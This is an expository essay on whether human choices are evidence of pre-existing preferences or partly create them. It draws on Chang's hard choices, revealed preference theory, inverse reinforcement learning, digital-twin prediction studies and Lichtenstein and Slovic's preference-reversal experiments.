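# Whether human choices are evidence of preferences or partly constitute them

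## What is the difference between revealing a preference and making one?

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another, such as tea over coffee. Economists, and many of the engineers who build AI systems, learn about preferences by watching what people choose. They take the evidential view, which holds that a preference exists before the choice and that the choice is evidence of it. But some psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for one. Some philosophers also argue that deciding is part of what makes it true that a person wants something or has reason to pursue it.

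Suppose Ana, who trained in both medicine and philosophy, has two job offers, one as a hospital physician and one as a university philosopher. She has visited both places and read both contracts. The hospital offers patients she could help and a secure income, while the university offers intellectual excitement, and neither job seems better to her overall. When the hospital adds $500 a year to its offer, she is glad of the money but no closer to a decision. She has to answer by Friday. On Monday, an AI system that has learned a lot about her predicts that she will choose medicine.

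Does the system know what Ana prefers, or only what she will do?

### Why Ana's choice is hard

In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) describes a hard choice as one in which each option is better in some relevant respects, yet neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Ana may instead be indifferent because the two jobs tie. Philosophers use the small-improvement test to check for ties. Here, M is the original hospital job, P is the philosophy job, and M+ is the hospital job with the extra $500.

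1. Ana prefers neither M nor P to the other.
2. She prefers M+ to M.
3. She does not prefer M+ to P.

If M and P tied, then anything Ana preferred to M she would also have to prefer to P, and the extra $500 would settle the matter. It does not, so the jobs do not tie. Nor is this a rounding error. If $500 is too little for Ana to care about, the hospital can offer more, until she clearly prefers the improved job to the original, and she may still be stuck. (A large enough raise would end the difficulty, of course. The test needs only one improvement that she notices and that leaves her undecided.)

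Chang states the test in terms of what is better. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, states it in terms of what a person prefers, as above. The two versions can give different answers, since one job might be better for Ana even though she ranks neither above the other.

Real people seem to answer as Ana does. Messerli and Reuter (2017), in *Hard Cases of Comparison*, ran the first experiments on such cases, and a significant majority of participants gave the pattern of answers that the test predicts. In later experiments, most people gave that pattern only when the choice was important, such as a choice of career.

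The test shows only what Ana's state of mind is not. Perhaps nobody can compare the two jobs, or perhaps, as Chang proposes, they stand in a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. A minority of philosophers hold that hard choices are hard only because the chooser is ignorant. If they are right, Ana merely fails to see which job is better for her, and a sufficiently well-informed AI could tell her.

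Chang answers with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You are the authority on that and have tasted both, yet you may still find that neither tastes better, even after someone adds whipped cream to the pie. Wang uses Sartre's story of a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, and argues that the choice would stay hard even if the student had an accurate forecast of how each path would turn out. These cases make it plausible that ignorance is not the whole explanation. They do not rule out ignorance in Ana's case, and Chang grants that people facing hard choices are usually ignorant of something too.

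### Four claims about choosing

Writers who reject the evidential view, or who just dislike the idea of an AI choosing for people, tend to draw on four different claims. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

| Claim | Kind of claim | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| People form preferences when someone asks for them | Causal | Ana has no ranking of the jobs until the hospital calls for her answer |
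| Choosing changes later preferences | Causal | A year into medicine, she ranks it further above philosophy than on the day she chose |
| Deciding creates reasons, or makes someone who they are | Constitutive | By committing herself to the care of patients, she gains a reason for medicine that she did not have before |
| People care who chose | About value | She would resent it if her father had accepted the hospital's offer for her |

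The claim that asking people for a preference can create one comes from experimental psychology. According to Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, preferences are often "constructed—not merely revealed" when a researcher elicits them. One well-known sign of this is that wording affects people's answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a review of how preferences form and change, cites the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the odds are identical. Where a question produces a ranking, the evidential view is false, because the person had no earlier ranking for the answer to report. But people do not need to construct every preference, such as one for a pay rise over a pay cut. Slovic has in mind options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, including jobs,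 careers and surgical treatments.

The claim that choosing changes later preferences is also causal, but it is compatible with the evidential view. Ana's choice on Friday could be both good evidence of a slight leaning she had on Thursday and a cause of the much stronger leaning she has a year later. This makes it difficult to infer from her later preference what she wanted all along. According to Kanwal and Tran, choosing alters preferences mostly when the initial ones are weak or uncertain, as Ana's were.

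The constitutive claim is that a choice is partly what makes something a preference, rather than a cause of it. Slovic opens his paper with an old joke, taken from Tversky and Thaler, about three baseball umpires. The third says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic uses the line to illustrate how asking produces preferences, but it fits the constitutive claim better. The umpire's call makes a pitch count as a strike under the rules, rather than causing it to become one as heat causes water to boil. Chang thinks something comparable happens in a hard choice. When the reasons a person already has do not settle the matter, she can put her will behind some feature of one option, such as the care of patients, and that act itself creates a new reason to choose that option. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, compares people in ordinary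 choices to detectives looking for the right answer, and people in hard choices to authors writing the next line of their lives.

An experiment can measure whether people like an option more after choosing it, but that measurement cannot settle the constitutive claim that committing oneself to an option creates a reason for it. A drug or a false memory could in principle cause Ana to be as devoted to medicine as a decision would have. If the constitutive claim is right, the drug would still not have given her a commitment. Chang does not think that every choice involves a commitment. People also "drift" into an option because it is the safest or would please their parents, and then they choose it without creating any reason for it.

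People can care who makes a choice whether or not they already had a preference about the outcome. Ana might have wanted to be a doctor since she was six and still mind that her father signed the contract. Economists use the term "procedural utility" for the value a person gets from how an outcome came about. If experiments find a lot of it, that would not count against the view that choices are evidence of preferences.

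### Predicting a preference that does not yet exist

If Ana's AI never erred, it would be a perfect preference model, an imagined system that correctly predicts every choice a person would make if asked. Such a model might seem to prove the evidential view. If it can predict on Monday what Ana will choose on Friday, it must be detecting something in her on Monday, presumably her preference.

The argument fails because a prediction needs only present facts that lead to the choice, and these can be the causes of a preference that has not yet formed. The model's prediction might draw on how Ana reasons under pressure, which friends she will phone on Wednesday, and the fact that the head of the hospital will ask for her answer in a way that reminds her of her patients. These facts could be enough to predict that she will prefer medicine by Friday, even though on Monday she prefers neither option.

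Suppose Ana decides by tossing a coin, and the model has enough data about her thumb and the coin to predict correctly that she will choose medicine. Nobody would conclude from this that she had preferred medicine all along.

In one study that Slovic reviews, people adjusted pairs of options until they found both equally attractive. The pairs included baseball players with different batting averages and numbers of home runs, and typists who differed in speed and accuracy. In a later session, people chose between the options they had made equal. If the options had really tied, we would expect random choices. Instead, people tended to choose the option that was better on the more important dimension, so their choices were predictable even though they had earlier indicated no preference.

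For the other study, Lichtenstein and Slovic went to a Las Vegas casino and offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and the second a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79, with some chips to lose in either case. Of the people who chose the safer bet, 87% then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. The researchers had predicted this reversal, on the theory that people attend more to the probabilities when they choose and more to the payoffs when they set a price. A model that used this theory and was given the question in advance could predict both answers correctly, but there would be no single ranking of the bets for it to predict. So a perfect model of Ana has to include how someone will ask her the question as well as facts about her, and its forecast of "medicine" may apply to only one way of asking.

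A defender of the evidential view can reply that one of the two answers reflects the true ranking and the other distorts it. The casino results alone do not rule this out, but they do show that successful prediction is not enough to settle the question.

A cleverer reply depends on what "preference" means. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that the word can mean a disposition to choose one option over another, a liking for the chosen option, or an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. Suppose it means the disposition. If it is true on Monday that Ana would choose medicine when asked, then she already has the preference on Monday, and the perfect model has found it after all.

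The dispositional sense of preference makes the evidential view true more or less by definition, but it has serious drawbacks. Ana, who tossed a coin, would count as preferring medicine, and most of the gamblers who chose the safer bet would have opposite preferences at the same moment. The dispositional sense may be all a firm needs to forecast demand, but it is much less useful for deciding what Ana wants, since on Monday she has neither a liking nor a judgement that favours one job.

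A record of choices also doesn't show whether a choice revealed a preference or made one. Ana must take one job or the other, and her choice will look exactly like that of a colleague who has wanted to be a doctor since childhood. Revealed preference theory, the method economists use to infer preferences from choices, cannot distinguish the two women because, as Wang explains, it assumes that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.

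None of this shows that preferences are constructed, because people's predictability does not establish whether their preferences exist before they choose. A person can hold a firm preference that outsiders fail to predict, or form a new one that they predicted.

### If the AI accepts the job for her

Chang's *Human in the Loop!* describes a career app that reports how often people with a psychological profile similar to the user's have succeeded as lawyers or as graphic designers. The user weighs this information and then decides, so the app is an aid. Chang contrasts aids with machines that substitute for human decisions. She thinks these substitutes are already here and will multiply. She does not want to ban them, but proposes that designers build them to recognise hard choices and ask for human input.

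A perfect preference model would be a far better substitute than any career app, because it would predict Ana's own decision rather than how people like her fare. Suppose that on Thursday night the model acts on its forecast, accepting the hospital's offer in Ana's name and declining the university's. She would have made the same choice on Friday, so the job and the salary are the same either way. What, if anything, has she lost by not making the choice herself?

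On the evidential view, Ana loses very little by not being asked, since she has the job she preferred and was spared a bad week. But suppose she would have formed her preference only on being asked. The model correctly predicted what she would have come to prefer, but because nobody asked her, she never formed that preference, and the job satisfies no ranking she has. If choosing strengthens later preferences, she may also end up less attached to medicine than if she had chosen it herself, although the work itself might make up the difference.

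The constitutive view implies that people lose something when a machine makes a hard choice for them, even if they later become enthusiastic about the work it chose. In a talk at Oxford in February 2025, summarised in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang accepted that machines can predict how people would commit themselves in hard choices. But she argued that without the actual commitment, human and machine values will drift apart, because what people do in hard choices helps determine what they value afterwards. Kozlovski likewise thinks it would be easy to write an algorithm that tells people what to do in a hard choice, but he objects that they would be giving up the power to shape who they are.

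Wang agrees with Chang that people can resolve hard choices by deliberating, and argues that current AI agents are untrustworthy and unreliable because they cannot identify such choices. But Wang objects that Chang does not clearly explain why AI has to identify them, when nobody demanded this of earlier computer systems that made decisions. The stakes also matter. Wang's own choice between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona may be hard in the technical sense, yet picking one arbitrarily seems entirely appropriate. Chang, however, thinks that even choosing a haircut or a toaster can be an occasion for commitment. Ana's choice of career is a better test than any of these, because it is the kind of decision people are most reluctant to hand over. If she has lost something by Friday, it must be something that a correct prediction could not have given her.

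## How are preferences inferred from choices, and how accurate are the predictions?

Ana's career is a difficult case for the evidential view. The view looks much stronger for grocery shopping, because economists can often derive a ranking from a shopper's past purchases that predicts later ones. AI developers now do something similar with clicks, ratings and answers to questions.

### Samuelson's test of consistency

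In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to build a theory of consumer demand from things anyone can observe, such as prices and purchases, without referring to anything in the consumer's mind. Economists at the time explained purchases by "utility", which most of them thought nobody could measure. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes Samuelson's worry that this left economics on shaky foundations. In his theory, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first or is indifferent between them.

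A shopper's preferences can be inferred from her purchases only if those purchases are consistent. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, one who buys basket A when she could have afforded basket C never buys C when she could afford A.

Suppose Ben and Carla each have $10 a week to spend on coffee and cake. In the first week a coffee costs $1 and a cake $2. In the second week the prices swap.

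| Basket | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 2 coffees, 4 cakes | $10 | $8 |
| B: 2 coffees, 6 cakes | $14 | $10 |
| C: 4 coffees, 2 cakes | $8 | $10 |

Both buy A in the first week. In the second week Ben buys B. He could have had A for $8, so he has revealed that he likes B at least as much. This is consistent with his buying A in the first week, when B cost $14 and he couldn't afford it.

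In the first week, Carla bought A when she could have bought C for $8. In the second week, she bought C when she could have bought A for $8. No single ranking puts A above C and also C above A, so Carla violates the axiom. She may have a good explanation, such as a change of taste or a visitor who drinks a lot of coffee, but we can't tell from the two receipts.

If a person picks one option from every set she might face and her choices satisfy the axiom, she behaves as if she ranked all her options and always took the highest one available. The chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* calls this the revelation theorem. Suppose she picks x over y and y over z. Offered all three, she cannot pick z, because she picked y when z was available, and she cannot pick y, because she picked x over it. She therefore picks x, and since z was also on offer, she must pick x when the choice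 is only between x and z. Repeating this argument puts all her options in a single order.

Economists see what shoppers choose only at the prices the shoppers face, so the weak axiom was not quite enough for the theory of demand. Hendrik Houthakker added the missing restrictions in 1950, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to use a finite list of purchases to construct a utility function, which represents a ranking with numbers. Economists now fit such functions to observed choices and use them to predict others.

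So anyone can check the evidential view's method. A person's choices can fail the test, as Carla's did, and if they pass, the ranking inferred from them gives predictions that could turn out wrong.

### A pattern in choices or a state of mind

The revelation theorem shows that a consistent chooser acts as if she had a ranking. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether having a ranking involves anything more than choosing this way. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) uses "behaviourism" for the view that preferences merely re-describe what people do, and "mentalism" for the view that they are real but not directly observable, like electrons.

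Behaviourists hold that a preference consists of a person's choices and is not a separate state that the choices reveal. This differs from Chang's constitutive view because behaviourists count every choice, even one Ana makes by tossing a coin. They can still accept much of the evidential view, since a few observed choices may be good evidence of the larger pattern of choices.

The best-known objection to behaviourism is that preferences determine choices only in combination with beliefs, as Hausman (2011) argues in *Revealed-Preference Theory*. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates this with the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, although she is alive and he could have eloped with her. If preferring an option were just choosing it over an available alternative, Romeo would have preferred death to eloping with Juliet.

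Economists do not consistently use "preference" in the technical sense that would let a behaviourist reply that Romeo did prefer death. When Donald Trump won the 2016 election, shares in private prisons rose sharply because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing them. To explain this, economists have to mention what investors believed and that they prefer higher returns, which they cannot simply choose. Game theorists also need preferences between outcomes that a player cannot choose. To predict whether Darcy will propose to Elizabeth in *Pride and Prejudice*, they need to know that he would rather she accepted, which is her choice. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman had already urged economists to abandon the notion of revealed preference.

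Behaviourists could define preferences by what people would choose if they had the option. This definition allows Darcy to have a preference about Elizabeth's answer even though he can't choose it. But it gives up Samuelson's aim of mentioning only what economists can observe, and predictions about hypothetical choices still depend on beliefs.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural reading but concedes that economists should describe a person's options in a way that fits her beliefs about them. On this approach, Romeo, who believed Juliet was dead, chose death over life without her. Economists can still leave open whether habit, impulse or long deliberation caused the choice, which lets them apply the same theory to very different choosers, including rats and pigeons.

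Thoma also doubts that people have the mental states that mentalists need. Someone drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because coffee would make her nervous in an important meeting. To treat her as consistent, an economist has to say she prefers coffee-on-a-day-without-a-meeting to tea-on-a-day-without-a-meeting, and so on for everything else that might change her mind. Most people never form attitudes this detailed, only simpler ones such as liking coffee and wanting to stay calm.

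Another complaint about behaviourism is that its explanations are circular. If preferring coffee is nothing more than choosing it, then "she chose coffee because she prefers it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by showing that many facts fit one pattern, without naming a cause. One preference ranking might account for hundreds of Ben's purchases.

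Beck is not persuaded by these defences. Thoma's rule is to include in an option's description any feature that would change the person's choice if she believed it was present. Beck argues that such a feature matters because the person's preferences are sensitive to it, so the rule still relies on preferences. Thoma could answer that how someone would choose if she believed otherwise is still a fact about choice. Beck's other point is harder to answer. Suppose we watch the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. Her record fits a person who always prefers coffee as well as it fits one who would switch to tea under pressure. We can distinguish these two people with a claim about the mechanism that produces her choices, but not with a summary of the choices we saw.

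Beliefs matter even more to someone who acts on another person's behalf. Suppose the university's latest email goes to Ana's spam folder, she concludes that the offer has lapsed, and she accepts the hospital job. An AI might have predicted that choice correctly. But if it then inferred that she preferred medicine and declined the university's offer, which was still open, it would be rejecting an option she might have preferred because of her false belief, much as Romeo killed himself because he wrongly believed Juliet was dead.

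### How machines learn from choices

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores what happens, and the AI learns behaviour that earns a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the AI observes behaviour and works out which reward function would explain it. A system that watches a careful driver could copy her steering, but if it works out that she wants to arrive quickly without hitting anyone, it can also cope with roads she never drove on.

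Real people make mistakes, so the system needs some assumption about how often they fail to choose what they want. A common one is that people are noisily rational, so that they usually pick the better option and pick worse ones less often the worse they are. With two options, this gives a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. If option A has score a and option B has score b, then

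P(A chosen over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose a user compares two answers from a chatbot, one with a score of 2 and the other with a score of 1. The chance that she picks the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. If the scores were equal it would be 50%, and if they differed by 3 it would be about 95%.

AI developers use the formula in reverse, collecting many human comparisons of answers and finding the scores that make those comparisons most probable. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If people pick the first answer 73 times out of 100, the developers infer that its score is about 1 higher than the second's. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability as scores of 2 and 1, because only the gap matters. An even split gives a gap of zero, whether people consider the answers equally good or find the choice hard and happen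 to split evenly.

In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to act in ways that teach the machine, and gives the machine a reason to ask before it does anything drastic. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that Ana wants the hospital job. Picking the wrong job would lower her reward by 100 points, and the bother of a question would lower it by 5. Acting without asking has an expected loss of 30 points, so the assistant should ask. If it were 99% sure, the expected loss would be 1 point, and it should act without asking.

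A machine with no uncertainty about Ana's reward function would never ask her. This kind of assistance game formalizes the view that choices are evidence of preferences, because Ana's reward function is fixed before play begins and her answer matters only for the information it carries. If Ana would instead form her preference by answering, or gain a reason by committing herself, then the game leaves out something she gets from being asked.

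### Why perfect prediction does not reveal a person's goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system that has watched a person long enough to predict everything she will do in any situation could still be entirely wrong about what she wants.

Their argument splits a person into two parts. One is her reward function, meaning what she is after. The other is her "planner", which turns those goals into behaviour and includes all her biases and blunders. The system can see only the behaviour, and many pairs of goals and planners lead to exactly the same behaviour. Here are four that fit everything Ana does:

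- She wants much what her friends think she wants, and pursues it fairly well, with some familiar human failings.
- She wants nothing at all, and would behave this way whatever her goals were.
- She wants to do precisely what she does at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants precisely the opposite, and gets it wrong every time.

More observation cannot distinguish the four descriptions, because they all make the same predictions. For any reward function, some planner would produce Ana's behaviour from it.

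Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. The last three descriptions need little more than a record of Ana's behaviour and a line or two of code. The sensible description has to specify her biases as well, so it comes out longer. Even if we start from the sensible description, we can reverse her goals and also reverse her planner, so that she pursues the opposite of what she wants. The two changes cancel out, the program is hardly any longer, and the system now believes that Ana wants the reverse of what she does want. (The argument about simplicity is partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a strange language in which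 the sensible description was the shortest.)

The usual assumption of noisy rationality avoids the problem by fixing in advance how preferences lead to choices. But people also make systematic errors. If someone resolves every morning to stop smoking but lights a cigarette every evening, a system that treats all errors as random will assign a higher and higher probability to her wanting to smoke.

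Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer preferences, a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what mistakes they make, which it cannot learn from behaviour alone. Humans seem to share many of these assumptions. When a friend blunders away her queen at chess, we assume she made a mistake, not that she wanted to lose. If we asked her, we would still have to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wanted, because her answer is also behaviour.

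A defender of the evidential view can accept all this and still hold that choices can be evidence of preferences given reasonable assumptions about people, just as fingerprints are evidence of who was in a room given some knowledge about fingers. But the result does show that no record of choices, however large, makes those assumptions unnecessary. For example, a preference model could correctly predict every choice Ana makes for the rest of her life without identifying which of them were mistakes.

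### How well AI predicts individuals

No existing system comes close to that. Researchers usually test a "digital twin", a language model given a lot of information about one person and asked to answer as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) described the best-known early test in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and their twins then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The first version of the paper became famous for finding that the twins matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The current version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds survey answers to the interviews.

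Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested a harder kind of prediction in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave each digital twin a person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then used it to predict her responses in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's actual answer, so a guess of 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833 if the person said 5.

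| Test | Twin with rich personal information | Prediction with no information about the individual | Same people asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: survey answers, exact matches | 72.8% | 59.3% | 79.5% |
| Park and colleagues: games for real money, average error (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Peng and colleagues: new studies, closeness | 0.748 | 0.734 | Asked only once |

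The twins predicted people's survey answers 92% as accurately as people's own repeat answers did. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would have scored 75% on the same measure, so the personal information added only 17 percentage points.

In the games, people made decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger. Interviews and surveys did not improve the twins' predictions here, and predicting the average choice for everyone worked about as well as any of the twins. Park and colleagues attribute this to the twins choosing what would earn the most money more often than people did. This matters for the evidential view because that view concerns what people choose, and the twins' successes were mostly in predicting opinions and personality.

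In the new studies, twins given a person's answers to 500 questions were not significantly more accurate than twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party. Peng and colleagues also checked how well the twins predicted which people would give higher answers than others. The average correlation was 0.20, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.145 using demographic facts alone. The November 2026 study *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, which tested predictions of personality, likewise concludes that low average error is not evidence that a model has captured an individual.

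Most of what the twins missed could in principle have been predicted. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) set aside the average answer to each question and looked only at how each person differed from it. The same people had answered some of the questions twice, about four weeks apart, and about 61% of the variation in these differences was stable. Very little of the variation came from a general tendency to give high or low answers. Most was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but can't stand cilantro. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this specific part, while the twins recovered about a tenth.

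These results give the evidential view some support, because people's answers reveal many stable peculiarities that a strong model fails to predict, even when given a lot of other information about them. The support is limited because both rounds used the same questions, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers showed that wording a question differently can reverse the ranking. The other 39% of the variation came from answers that changed within a month, because people were careless, changed their minds or had no settled answer.

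Park and colleagues report better results than Ahn and colleagues. Their twins agreed with the right person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, so they had clearly learned something about individuals. Part of the reason may be that Park and colleagues used a newer model. Ahn and colleagues analysed predictions from GPT-4.1 and other systems that are now well behind the best. The subject matter probably makes a difference too. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, the twins recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part for people's support for government policies, but less than 1% for other questions. Twins seem to do well when their records bear on the question, and a person's political attitudes tend to be related to each other. Ana's file may contain nothing that predicts whether she would rather treat patients or write about Kant.

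Other researchers have trained models directly on behaviour in experiments. The 2025 paper *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduced the most prominent of these, Centaur, which was trained on over 10 million trials from about 60,000 people in 160 tasks. According to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, Centaur outperformed every model that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Smaller models have since matched it on many of the tasks. In a test of loss aversion reported in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Centaur and a model a fifth of its size both typically gave about a 60% probability to the option people chose, where guessing would give 50%.

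The model Centaur predicts a person's next choice from her recent choices, but it does worse when it has to produce a whole series of choices itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a task in which the better option changes partway through. People switch to the new one after several trials, but in some runs Centaur never did. Pirolli argues that Centaur models behaviour but not thought.

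### Showing an AI what you want, or telling it

An AI that chooses for someone could learn what she wants from her past choices or from her written instructions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches. In the experiment, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's 13 choices, and another received her instructions. Both then predicted what she would choose in 13 new pairs, with real money at stake.

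The AI was right 74% of the time when given the person's 13 choices, 71% when given the written instructions, and 65% when given no information about the person. Two choices could be enough to match the written instructions if they came from the more difficult questions. The researchers also fitted a standard economic model of attitudes to risk, a descendant of Samuelson's method, to the same 13 choices. In this narrow setting, it did as well as the AI, at 75%.

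The instructions did worse mainly because people are bad at writing them. When Claude wrote a description of each person from her choices, another copy of Claude that read the description got 73% of its predictions right. The participants tended to write about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote more about "expected value", the average payout of a lottery.

Some people's choices are also hard to describe briefly. Many people prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. These preferences are inconsistent under standard expected utility theory, because the second pair of options is the first with both chances divided by four. Both methods were less accurate for people who showed more patterns of this sort, but accuracy fell more with the written instructions.

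The experiment treats a person's later choices as the truth about what she wants, so an AI gets full credit for predicting a mistake. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that this would be a problem where choices differ from stated wishes, as they do for habitual procrastinators.

Each participant also chose which of the two AIs would act for her. When one AI was more accurate, 56% chose it, which is not significantly better than chance.

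## Do people have preferences before they are asked?

Ellis and Huang asked people to choose between lotteries. If they had also asked people to price each lottery, many of the prices would probably have contradicted the choices. Such contradictions are the best-known evidence that people often have no preference until they are asked for one.

The evidential view seems to require what psychologists call procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should produce the same ranking. Slovic compares this with weighing. You can put two stones on opposite sides of a balance or weigh each one separately on a scale, and the same stone will turn out to be heavier. If preferences were like weights, it would not matter whether a researcher asked people to choose between two things or to price each of them.

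### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets like the following.

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94 |

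Suppose Omar would rather play the safer of two bets. When he is later asked for the lowest price at which he would sell each one, he says $3.90 for the safer bet and $6 for the riskier. He has now ranked each bet above the other, which is called a preference reversal.

Someone could exploit Omar if he acted on all of his answers. He would pay $6 for the riskier bet, which is what he says it is worth to him. He would then swap it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and sell that for $3.90. He would end up $2.10 poorer with no bet, and someone could repeat the same trades with him.

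In the first experiment, 173 students considered imaginary bets, and 73% of them priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. Students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they went on to reverse them in this way, so indifference does not explain the reversals. Carelessness does not explain them either, because careless people should reverse in both directions. Students chose the safer bet and priced the riskier one higher in 42.5% of cases, but did the opposite in only 3.1%.

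Reversals were less common when students said how much they would pay for a bet than when they said how much they would sell it for. But reversals still occurred among 14 students who played for real money after long instructions. The researchers tried to talk 11 of these students out of their reversals. Six gave in after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing how someone could take their money, as in Omar's case. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

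*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) gives the full results of Lichtenstein and Slovic's casino study. When players chose the safer of two favourable bets, they priced the riskier one higher 81% of the time. When they chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only 10% of the time. Seven of the 44 players who finished a game worked as dealers in Las Vegas, so experience with gambling does not seem enough to prevent reversals. The players used their own money, although most chose chips worth only 5 cents.

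The researchers propose that people who price an attractive bet start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds, but not far enough. They therefore put a high price on a bet with a $16 prize even when the chance of winning is small. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Slovic reports later evidence for this explanation. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which are harder to convert into a price.

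Preference reversals also occur without gambling. When people were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

### Economists try to make the reversals disappear

Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, wrote that their experiments were "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws. One was that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made participants behave oddly. Grether and Plott offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, the preference reversals remained.

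Other economists raised the stakes or put the money on a desk in front of the participants, and still found many reversals. The most successful attempts to eliminate reversals used markets in which people repeated the task, got feedback and paid harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic writes that two such studies, one by Cox and Grether, eradicated the effect, but Collins and James (2015) say only that Cox and Grether reduced it.

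Few important decisions resemble those markets. Ana will choose between medicine and philosophy once or perhaps twice, and no one will penalize her for being inconsistent.

### Uncovering a preference or building one

Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference from whatever the question makes prominent. In one study he describes, people considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives.

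Slovic thinks choosing encourages people to go by the most important consideration, which is easy to do and easy to justify. Filling in a number requires them to trade lives against money. Similarly, Ana may think mostly about patients if the hospital asks which job she wants, but more about money if it asks what salary would make the jobs equally attractive.

Slovic and two colleagues draw a practical lesson from this for surveys that ask people to value things like clean air. If people don't already hold such a value, the survey's designer can't uncover it as an archaeologist would, and has to work more like an architect, helping people build a value they can defend.

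Some evidence does support the evidential view's reply that people have a true ranking, which one of their two answers distorts. To find the source of reversals, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also had people choose between each bet and a sum of cash. The choices themselves formed a cycle in only 10% of the reversals. Most often, people had overpriced the riskier bet. Omar, for example, might ask $6 for it but take $5 in cash over playing it.

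People's choices among bets and cash were usually consistent with a single ranking, but that doesn't show the ranking was the true one. The road safety study suggests that choosing has its own bias, and Slovic warns that "overpricing" only means pricing something higher than one's choices imply.

### Arbitrary prices and orderly rankings

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report that an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for ordinary goods. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then gave the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

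But over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, another computer accessory. They seemed to know which product they preferred, but not how much money either was worth to them.

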